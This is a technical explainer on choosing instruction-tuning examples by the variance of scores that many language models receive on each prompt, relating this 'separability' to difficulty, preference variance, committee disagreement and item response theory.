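# Selecting training examples by the variance of scores across many models

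## Training data, reward scores and model pools

Pretraining on an enormous body of text teaches a large language model to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, largely with examples that each pair a prompt (an instruction or question a user might type) with one or more answers. Open collections contain hundreds of thousands to millions of these examples. Training on all of them is expensive, and many are repetitive or poor. Data selection means trying to pick a subset that trains a model at least as well as the full collection.

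Many selection methods rate each example with a single model, but separability requires a pool of models. A researcher gives the same prompt to every model in the pool, scores the answers, and calculates the variance of the scores. High variance means that some models did well on the prompt and others did badly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CrowdSelect* that such prompts distinguish stronger models from weaker ones and are therefore worth training on.

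### Why a small set can be enough

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for small training sets. It trained a model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with answers, three quarters of them from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and tended to prefer them to the answers of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. To explain this, the paper proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a thousand good examples can achieve a lot because post-training has little left to teach.

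Another explanation is that large training sets are full of redundancy. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on increasing fractions of three question-answering datasets. With most selection methods, accuracy stopped rising at or before half the data. Random choice was one of those methods, and often the best. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an average score of 69.5 from training on all 62,562 reasoning examples, and the same score from the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning. Drawing 15,607 examples at random gave 69.0, a difference well within the noise. The researchers had predicted that selection would score more than two points higher.

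The evidence that a small set can match a large one is much stronger than the evidence that the match depends on which examples were chosen. Any selection method reported to do well against the full dataset should also be compared with a random draw of the same size.

Some methods pass that test. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for selecting 10,000 examples, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. Several methods did worse with the larger pool. But one method, which selects training examples whose internal representation in the model resembles that of sample questions from the target task, improved from an average of 46.4 to 50.5, while random draws balanced across sources fell from 42.2 to 41.1. *Data-DPO* (2026) describes a method that fits the selection to the model being trained. With 5% of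 the examples in an image-reasoning dataset, that model reached 102.73% of the performance it achieved with the full dataset.

Pandia and colleagues also offer an explanation for why selection methods often do worse than random selection. The methods they tested ranked examples by how difficult they were for the model being trained, and the top-ranked examples tend to come from a few parts of the dataset. The more a selected subset's composition differed from that of the full dataset, the lower the resulting accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Separability also ranks prompts by a single number, so it could have the same problem.

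### Training on what has been selected

The selection method chooses prompts, but the student (the model being trained) also needs an answer to each prompt, or a pair of answers, depending on the training method.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses one answer per prompt. Given the prompt and the first part of the answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the answer's actual next token more probable, and repeats this for every token of every answer in the dataset. The loss, which training minimizes, is the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the given answer, and *p* the probability that the student assigns to that answer. SFT trains the student to imitate the answer, so the student can pick up the answer's faults as well as its strengths. The answer therefore has to be chosen separately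 from the prompt. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues keep 1,000 prompts and pair each with the pool's highest-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers per prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler route to a goal that until then had required reinforcement learning. In the older procedure, developers first train a separate model to score answers and then let the student generate text and chase high scores. DPO works on the pairs directly, with this loss:

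$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer (the winner) and *y_l* the rejected one (the loser). π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student, with its current weights θ, assigns to answer *y*. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before DPO began. The log-ratio *h*(*y*) measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer, and the loss computes it for both answers in the pair. The positive number β sets how strongly the loss keeps the student close to the reference model. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

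At the first step, the student and the reference model are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and every pair has a loss of −log ½, about 0.69. If the student then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can also fall while both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Pairs differ in how strongly they change the student, which matters a good deal when choosing prompts for preference training.

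DPO removes the scoring model from the training loop, but each pair of answers still needs a label showing which is better. For sizable datasets, another model usually provides that label.

### How an answer gets its score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. It is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it is trained on pairs of answers that people or other models have compared. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer *y*₁ is preferred to answer *y*₂ for prompt *x* is σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts *r* until these probabilities fit the recorded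 comparisons as well as possible.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the result. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore determine the scores only up to such a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 need not mean the same thing on two different prompts.

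Reward models also make obvious mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,865 prompts. On most of these, the model had to score one good answer above three bad ones, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The best reward model averaged 84.1%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which come up again below, averaged 75.8% and 73.1%. Both scored only a little over 40% on prompts with an exact constraint, such as a ban on the letter *u*.

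Many of these errors are systematic, so averaging reduces them less than it would random errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, most of them close to the best then available. Padding a correct answer to a school mathematics problem made it beat a wrong answer more often under an older model and less often under several newer ones, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier preference for longer answers. Opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The reward models also scored answers higher or lower for resembling the style of particular language models, which can bias comparisons between language models.

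The alternative is to use a general-purpose language model as the judge, without special training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, mainly studied judges that pick the better of two answers or grade a single answer. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when the order of two very similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%. Length could also bias the verdicts. Making an answer longer by restating a list in other words, with no new content, misled two of the three judges in 91% of trials, but GPT-4 in only 9%.

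A scorer that does better on accuracy tests does not necessarily produce better training data. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled the same answers with a Skywork reward model and with a general-purpose Llama model that graded each answer from 0 to 9. The Skywork model scored 94.3 on the original RewardBench and the Llama model 84.0, yet models trained with DPO on the Llama grades scored 1.4 points higher on average. Scores are best treated as estimates of quality that carry the scorer's known biases, which also affect the variance of those scores.

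### Datasets with many answers per prompt

Computing separability requires several models' answers to the same prompt. Ordinary training sets do not contain these, and the datasets that do were created for other purposes.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wanted a large set of comparisons between model answers without paying people to make them. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. For each prompt they drew four models at random, which produced 255,864 answers in all. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, grading the four answers to a prompt together to keep the grades consistent. The pool includes large and small models from the same series so that similar styles appear at different levels of quality. If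 one style always came from the strongest model, a reward model could learn to recognise the style and ignore the quality.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues built Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo for *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), to find out which model's answers make the best SFT data for a small student. They collected answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts from each of 19 open models in six families, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The biggest model's answers were often not the best, and answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained almost every student better than those from the 27-billion-parameter version. A Llama 3 model wrote the prompts when given only the opening of a user's turn. The dataset that Li and colleagues used for CrowdSelect also includes scores from three reward models, the two Skywork models above and ArmoRM.

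In Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo, the same 19 models answer every prompt, so differences in variance between prompts reflect the prompts and the scoring. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has only four answers, from a newly drawn set of models, so the variance also depends on which models were drawn. A prompt answered by GPT-4 and Alpaca will tend to show a wider spread than one answered by four middling models, whatever the prompt is like.

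### How the studies measure success

To find out whether a selection worked, researchers train a student model on the selected examples and test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Three benchmarks recur in this literature. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions and grades each answer from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding prompts taken from real users and compares a model's answers head-to-head with those of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 makes a similar comparison on 805 prompts that are more ordinary. Its main figure is the length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to remove the advantage of longer answers, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. All three benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. They are described here because the studies use them, and they don't indicate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

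A language model does the grading in all three, so judge biases affect the results as well as the training data. If the scorer that picked the answers and the judge that grades the student both overrate confident prose, the student will look better than it is. Results from different studies are also hard to compare. For CrowdSelect, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the untuned Llama-3.2-3B as the Arena-Hard baseline, so a score of 80 in their study means beating a small base model rather than the standard baseline, a version of GPT-4. They checked the judge against human graders and found about 80% consistency, counting grades within one point of each other as consistent.

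The benchmarks also differ in precision. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of pairs among 20 leading models of the time that each benchmark could tell apart with confidence. The share was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% for MT-Bench, so small differences on MT-Bench deserve suspicion. The paper also calls this share "separability", but it describes a whole benchmark, whereas separability here describes a single prompt.

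A test is meant to distinguish between models, so it makes sense to build one from prompts on which their scores differ widely. Training data has a different purpose, and it is much less obvious that the same prompts are good to train on.

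## Separability as score variance, and how it differs from difficulty

If a pool has *N* models and the answer from model *j* to prompt *x* scores *s_j*, the separability of the prompt is

$$\text{Sep}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\,(s_j - \bar{s})^2, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

The variance of a prompt's scores is the average squared distance of each score from their mean. It is zero when all the scores are identical. Some software divides by *N* − 1 instead of *N*, the number of scores. If the same number of models answer each prompt, this multiplies every variance by the same factor and leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged.

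### How CrowdSelect uses the variance

For each prompt in Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo, Li and colleagues calculate the variance of the 19 answers' scores from one reward model (apparently Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, judging by matching figures elsewhere in the paper). They fine-tune a student on the 1,000 prompts with the highest variance, pairing each prompt with only its best-scoring answer, so the training set excludes the weak answers that made the variance high.

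Ranking by variance does not prevent repetition. Two of the five prompts with the highest separability are about installing OpenCV, an image-processing library, on the same version of Ubuntu. The full CrowdSelect method therefore sorts the prompts into 10 clusters of similar content and draws equally from each. It also combines separability with difficulty and with stability, which measures how closely scores follow model size within a family. The combination uses a prompt's percentile on each measure, so a prompt's variance affects the result only through its rank.

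Li and colleagues use the variance rather than the range, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because they say it better represents how the scores are distributed. The range depends on only two of the 19 answers. If 18 answers score 8 and one scores 0, the range is 8, and it is still 8 if ten answers score 8 and nine score 0. The variance is about 3.2 in the first case and 16 in the second. A single odd answer can affect the variance much more in a small pool than in a large one.

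They argue for training on high-variance prompts because a considerable share of the models do badly on them, so practice should teach the student whatever sets the successful models apart. They consider separability particularly suitable for "knowledge remembering or preference alignment", because some models do well on such datasets while others struggle. They recommend difficulty for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and planning. But models also differ widely in how well they do mathematics, so the stated reason doesn't explain why mathematics should be treated differently.

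### Four example prompts

The table below shows invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, for a pool of five models. Model A is the strongest overall and model E the weakest. Li and colleagues define difficulty as the negative mean of the scores, so an example with a difficulty of −1 is harder than one with a difficulty of −5.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
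| P1 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| P2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| P3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 | −6.4 | 10.24 |
| P4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

P1 is the kind of prompt Li and colleagues have in mind, where stronger models give better answers. On P2, weaker models give better answers, but the variance is the same because the formula does not depend on which model received which score.

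P3 has the highest separability of the four, although only one model did badly. That model's score of 0 is 6.4 below the mean, and the square of that distance, 40.96, is 80% of the total for all five models. Without squaring, the average distance from the mean is larger for P1 (2.8) than for P3 (2.56). High variance therefore doesn't guarantee that a large share of the models failed.

P4 is the most difficult prompt and has no separability. In this table, difficulty and separability rank the prompts in opposite orders. They don't always do so, but how far they can diverge depends on the kind of score.

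### What limits the variance

The variance equals the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean score. Suppose an answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and a share *p* of the models answer correctly. The mean score is then *p*. Squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it, so the mean of the squares is also *p*, and the variance is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). It peaks at 0.25 when half the models succeed and falls to zero when all or none do. With 19 models, a prompt that 3 get right has the same separability, about 0.13, as one that 16 get right.

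With right-or-wrong scoring, separability adds no information to difficulty, because the share of models that answer a prompt correctly determines both. The two criteria still select different prompts, since difficulty is highest when no model answers correctly and separability is highest when about half do.

With graded scores, the mean limits the variance but doesn't determine it. Dividing the scores in the table by 10 puts them between 0 and 1. The square of a number in that range is never larger than the number itself, so the mean of the squares cannot exceed the mean *m*, and the variance cannot exceed *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*). At a mean of 0.95, the variance is at most 0.0475, less than a fifth of the 0.25 maximum at a mean of 0.5. A prompt that nearly the whole pool answers very well or very badly must therefore have low separability. A prompt with a mean in the middle can have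 high separability but doesn't have to, since five scores of 0.5 have zero variance.

For the same reason, separability depends on both the prompt and the pool of models. If a researcher replaces the weak models in the pool with strong ones, the mean score on many prompts moves towards the top of the scale and the variance has to shrink. Prompts that separated the models of 2024 may not separate later ones. The exact limit on variance applies only to scales with fixed ends, so it does not apply to raw reward-model scores.

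If a prompt has only two answers, scoring *a* and *b*, each score is |*a* − *b*|/2 from the mean, so the variance is (*a* − *b*)²/4. Scores of 9 and 1 give a variance of 16. With two answers, ranking prompts by separability is the same as ranking them by reward gap, the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO pair.

This link weakens as the pool grows. The variance of the scores is the sum of the squared gaps over all pairs of answers, divided by *N*². For P1, the ten squared gaps add up to 250, so the variance is 250/25 = 10. A DPO pair, however, contains only two of the answers, and the best and worst answers are 8 points apart on P1, P2 and P3. With 19 answers, two prompts can have the same gap between best and worst while the variance of one is more than nine times that of the other.

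### Difficult prompts and unanswerable ones

Selecting by difficulty can favor problems that have no solution. Among the five prompts that Li and colleagues list as the most difficult in their dataset, one asks for the value of *x* at which *x*² + 3*x* − 2 equals (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2), which is impossible because the two sides always differ by 4. Another asks for positive integers *x* and *y* such that 1/(*x* + 3) = 3*y*, which is impossible because the left side is below 1 and the right side is at least 3. Yet the answer printed next to this second prompt arrives at *x* = 2. When a prompt has no good answer, the best of 19 attempts may still be wrong, in which case the student learns to imitate an error.

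Selecting by separability tends to exclude such prompts, since scores that are all low usually don't vary much. The five prompts with the highest separability are all answerable. Besides the two about OpenCV, they ask for a dish to impress food critics, unusual attractions for an American road trip, and high-end tailors in Italy.

Separability also has an advantage when the scores come from a reward model. Such scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which does not affect their variance. Adding 3 to all five scores on P1 would leave its variance at 10 but change its difficulty from −5 to −8, even though the answers would be no better.

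*Poolwise* (2026) tested six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34% to 64% of the variance in the reward models' scores, and for essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. Some of this dependence on the prompt is still informative. On the earlier HelpSteer dataset, a prompt's average reward score correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with its average human rating. When the reward models received one fixed instruction in place of each real prompt, the correlation dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15. The mean reward score is thus a rough but meaningful measure of difficulty.

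Adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change its separability, but stretching the scale of the scores does. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on programming prompts as on recipes, for answers that differ equally in quality, the programming prompts will have four times the variance. The top of a ranking across the whole dataset would then be mostly programming prompts.

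### Variation within a single model

A prompt can also produce answers of varying quality from one model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this with preference variance, or PVar. Their method samples *n* answers to a prompt from the student before DPO begins and scores them with a separate reward model *r*. It then converts each difference in score into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

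$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big), \qquad \widehat{\text{PVar}}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(\hat{p}_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

The mean probability is exactly ½ because every pair counts once in each order. PVar is close to zero when the answers are about equally good, and it cannot exceed 0.25. The paper's example of a low-PVar prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", to which a model gives much the same reply every time. A request for help hacking a computer has a high PVar because the replies may range from a proper refusal to harmful compliance. In the paper's theory, PVar limits how strongly a prompt can change the student during DPO.

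PVar is meant to capture the variation between repeated answers from one model, the student, while separability measures how much scores vary across a pool of models. If the student gives the same poor answer to a prompt every time and other models answer it well, the prompt can have high separability and a PVar of zero. In Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo, each model answers a prompt only once, so part of the apparent difference between models may be variation that would also appear if one model answered twice.

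The formulas differ as well. PVar uses a logistic function, which flattens out as the gap between scores grows. Two answers with scores 4 apart have a variance of 4 and a PVar of 0.23. At 8 apart, the variance quadruples to 16, but PVar rises only to 0.25. Guo and colleagues give a different reason for avoiding the variance of rewards. They argue that a prompt whose answers all have high and very similar rewards could still have high reward variance. This is incorrect, because similar rewards have a low variance however high they are.

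This changes the order of the prompts in the table. Suppose the five scores in each row were reward scores for five answers from one model. PVar would then be about 0.20 for P1 and 0.10 for P3, even though P3 has the higher variance. Six of the ten pairs on P3 consist of two equally good answers, and the one very bad answer can add only a limited amount to PVar, however low its score.

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) also samples several answers from a single model, but uses no quality scores. It measures how the answers spread out in the model's internal representation space and favours prompts with a wide and structured spread. Two equally good answers with very different content increase that spread but add nothing to PVar or separability.

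### Disagreement in a committee of models

The idea of choosing training examples on which several models disagree is much older than language models. It comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples a teacher will label. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced the best-known version in *Query by Committee* (1992). A committee of several models trains on the same labelled examples. The algorithm searches for an input that half of the models classify as positive and half as negative, and asks the teacher for the correct label. It then adds the labelled example to the training data, retrains the committee and repeats the process.

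In one of the paper's two test problems, the learner has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming numbers, and the teacher replies "higher" or "lower". Each committee member is a guess consistent with the replies so far. A number that splits the guesses evenly tends to lie near the middle of the remaining interval, so the reply rules out roughly half of that interval, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. Random queries mostly land outside the remaining interval, where the learner already knows the reply, so the error falls only in inverse proportion to their number.

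The algorithm looks for an even split, which is also where *p*(1 − *p*) peaks. But in a committee *p* is the share of members that vote "positive", whereas in separability it is the share of models that answer correctly. If five models give five different wrong answers to a question, they disagree completely, but the question's separability is zero.

Disagreement also has a different cause in the two settings. Committee members have learned from the same data and differ only on what those data leave open, so a split vote indicates missing information that the teacher's label supplies. The models in the CrowdSelect pool differ in size, training data and developer, so a small model may fail on a prompt simply because it is small. CrowdSelect also has no teacher, and uses the pool's best-scoring answer in place of the correct label. Of the four students that Li and colleagues trained, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct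 belonged to the pool. The exponential improvement that Seung and colleagues derived therefore doesn't carry over to separability. They showed it only for two simple problems with error-free labels, and left open how general it was.

Two years later, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) came closer to the variance criterion. It measured disagreement among networks with continuous outputs by how much those outputs varied, a quantity it called "ambiguity". Ambiguity is still the spread of the networks' predictions rather than of the scores given to those predictions.

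Researchers now apply the committee idea to language models too. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had three models from different companies label 825 utterances that human experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. The study uses this disagreement to choose which cases experts should review. Predictions varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider, and instructing a model to imitate individual experts produced little variation. The spread of scores in a pool of models probably also depends on which developers' models it includes.

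### The separability of a whole benchmark

In the Arena-Hard paper, Li and colleagues define a benchmark's "separability" as the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. They calculate the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the benchmark's recorded judgments and rescoring every model. Adding more prompts of the same kind can increase separability because it narrows the intervals. The variance of scores on a single prompt does not depend on how many prompts the benchmark has.

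*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) also defines separability differently, as the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, without squaring. It defines difficulty as the error rate of the best model, not an average over the pool. Applied to single prompts, that definition would make P1 easier than P3, because the best score is 9 on P1 and 8 on P3. By the negative mean, P3 is easier.

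The choice of prompts affects how well a benchmark separates models. For Arena-Hard, a language model rated prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. In the three pairs of models examined, the stronger model's advantage grew with the rating. A test of 250 highly rated prompts from another collection of user conversations separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random prompts from that collection.

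But a benchmark made of high-variance prompts does not necessarily separate models. P1 and P2 each have a separability of 10, yet all five models would score the same total, 10 points, on a test consisting of these two prompts.

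## When a spread of scores reflects ability

The case for separability assumes that a prompt with widely spread scores separates stronger models from weaker ones, which is true only if the stronger models get the better scores. P1, P2 and P3 all have a variance of about 10, but only P1 meets this condition. If models A to E have abilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation between ability and score is 0.98 on P1, −0.98 on P2 and exactly 0 on P3. Checking the condition requires some measure of ability.

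### Discrimination

People who design exams have the same problem. They use the term "discrimination" for how strongly scores on one question, or item, rise with the test-taker's general ability. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains that in classical test theory, discrimination is the correlation between people's scores on the item and on the whole test. Low discrimination suggests that the item does not measure what the rest of the test does, and the designers may need to drop it.

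The same calculation works for models and prompts. For each prompt, a researcher adds up each model's scores on all the other prompts and correlates these totals with the models' scores on that prompt. However, the totals are only as reliable as the scorer. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers on most prompts, the models with the highest totals may just be those that write the longest answers, and a prompt where long answers score higher will appear to have high discrimination.

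Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show why discrimination should be positive. They start from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score contains all the information its answers provide about its ability. It follows mathematically that a more able model is more likely to answer each question correctly, and that each question correlates positively with the total. A negative correlation therefore points to a faulty question, such as one with a wrong answer key, or to a benchmark that measures more than one ability. The researchers used this correlation and two related statistics to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and experts found flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions they checked.

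The study also tested variance across models as a way to find faulty questions. An earlier audit of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, used disagreement between models as a warning sign. Human annotators judged 88 of 997 GSM8K questions invalid, and the statistics based on correlation found these questions considerably faster than variance did. CrowdSelect, however, treats a wide spread of results as a reason to train on a question. Variance alone can't settle whether to distrust a given prompt or train on it.

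### The slope of an item

Item response theory describes discrimination with a curve instead of a correlation. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use its two-parameter model, which gives the probability that model *j* answers item *x* correctly:

$$p_j(x) = \sigma\big(a_x(\theta_j - b_x)\big)$$

Here θ_*j* is the model's ability, σ is the logistic function, and *b_x* is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Item response theory calls *b_x* the item's difficulty, whereas CrowdSelect uses the negative mean score as difficulty. The slope *a_x* is the item's discrimination. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above *b_x* has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. With a slope of 0.2, the chances are 55% and 45%, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which model gave it.

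Fisher information measures how precisely the answer to an item pins down a model's ability. The probability *p* changes with ability at a rate of *ap*(1 − *p*), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is *p*(1 − *p*). The information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

$$I = \frac{[a\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that the factor *p*(1 − *p*) gives more weight to items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, and *a*² gives more weight to items that discriminate strongly. If a model has an even chance on each of two items, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.2, the first provides 1 unit of information and the second provides 0.01.

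Separability has no counterpart to *a*². With right-or-wrong scoring it equals *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the share of the pool that answers correctly. Suppose that half the models in a large pool are one unit above *b* and half are one unit below. About half the pool will then answer correctly whether the slope is 2 or 0.2, so both items have a separability of about 0.25. The difference between them appears only when the variance is split into two parts:

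$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{Var}(p_j) + \overline{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

The first part of the variance comes from real differences between the models' chances of success. The second part, averaged over the pool, comes from luck in single answers. Real differences account for 58% of the variance when the slope is 2 but only 1% when it is 0.2, and luck accounts for the rest. Ranking by variance would rank the two items equally.

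Even if the slope is what matters, ranking prompts by slope is difficult because slopes are hard to estimate. As *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out, item response models assume a particular relationship between ability and success, and the common versions assume a single ability. The classical correlation needs fewer assumptions, but it is unreliable in a small pool. Among 19 models, a prompt whose scores are unrelated to ability has about a 1 in 40 chance of showing a correlation above 0.46. In a dataset of 100,000 such prompts, about 2,500 would exceed that value, more than the 1,000 prompts that CrowdSelect keeps.

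Discrimination also seems to depend on wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated slopes separately for translations of the same school mathematics problems. The rank correlation between two languages' slopes averaged only 0.103, ranging from −0.068 for English and Japanese to 0.275 for German and Russian. The paper concludes that the slope reflects surface features of each language version's wording. Estimation error may also explain some of the disagreement, but in either case a steep slope in one dataset is weak evidence of a steep slope in another.

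How well a question separates models, called its discrimination, also depends on its subject. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. High school psychology and high school government and politics were among the three subjects with the highest average discrimination. The three lowest were all in mathematics, though their questions were relatively hard. This pattern fits the advice from Li and colleagues to use separability for knowledge and difficulty for mathematics. It may also be a side effect of placing all models on one scale of ability. If that scale mostly reflects factual knowledge, mathematics questions will show low discrimination even if they separate models that are good at mathematics from those that are bad at it.

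### Where the variance comes from

Reward models give graded scores, so the right-or-wrong formula does not apply to them directly. A simple model of a graded score is

$$s_j(x) = \mu_x + a_x\theta_j + f_{k(j)}(x) + \varepsilon_j(x)$$

The term *μ_x* is the prompt's mean score, and *θ_j* is the model's ability, measured relative to the pool's average. The slope *a_x* is now the number of points one extra unit of ability adds on this prompt. The family effect *f* is the advantage or disadvantage that all models of family *k* share, for instance because they write in a similar style. The noise *ε* is everything else, including luck in the one answer a model gave and errors by the scorer.

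The prompt's mean is the same for every model, so it adds nothing to the variance. If the other three terms are uncorrelated across the pool, their variances add up:

$$\text{Sep}(x) = a_x^2\,\text{Var}(\theta) + \text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Only the first term reflects ability. It equals the separability multiplied by the squared correlation between ability and score. It is 9.68 out of 10 for both P1 and P2, and zero for P3, whose variance of 10.24 comes entirely from other sources. Because squaring the slope removes its sign, the term is the same for a prompt that ranks the models correctly and one that ranks them backwards. A selector therefore needs prompts with both a large first term and a positive slope.

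The sum assumes that the terms are uncorrelated. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which splits up the variance of model scores in a similar way, states that the effects must add together, average zero and be independent of each other. A pool of 19 models is unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. In the CrowdSelect pool, the Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, while the largest Phi-3 model has 14 billion. A prompt that suits the style of Llama 3.1 will raise the scores of some of the largest models. The family effect then correlates with ability, which adds a term of 2*a_x*Cov(θ, *f*) to the variance and makes the effect of style look like ability.

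The ability term dominates when the pool covers a wide range of ability and the scorer is reliable. Suppose ability contributes 9 to a prompt's variance, family 1 and noise 2. Ability then accounts for 75% of the total. In a pool whose abilities are half as spread out, the ability term falls to a quarter of its size, 2.25, and its share to 43%. The CrowdSelect pool is good by this measure, since it includes both very small and very large models.

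Even if ability accounts for most of the variance on average, sorting prompts by variance may not rank them well, because the ranking depends on how the ability and noise terms change from prompt to prompt. If ability contributed 9 on every prompt and noise contributed between 0 and 6, ability would account for most of the variance on every prompt, but noise alone would determine their order. Selecting the top 1% makes this worse, because a prompt can reach the top through an unusually large noise term.

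These components have been measured on benchmarks, but not on the CrowdSelect data. *AI Cartography* (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A model's architecture accounted for 4% to 6% of the variance in benchmark scores, the contributor who submitted it for 8% to 9%, and the choice of benchmark for 43% to 46%. This suggests that family effects are modest, but each score is an average over a whole benchmark. Effects that help a family on some prompts and hurt it on others largely cancel out in the average, so they could be much larger on single prompts.

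Results for single questions do show large effects of this kind. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) had models answer the same benchmarks repeatedly. Interactions between particular models and particular questions were among the biggest sources of variance, along with question difficulty and interactions between models and whole benchmarks. Differences between entire runs explained only 0.6% of the variance. But the analysis left 26.7% unexplained, which would include luck in individual answers.

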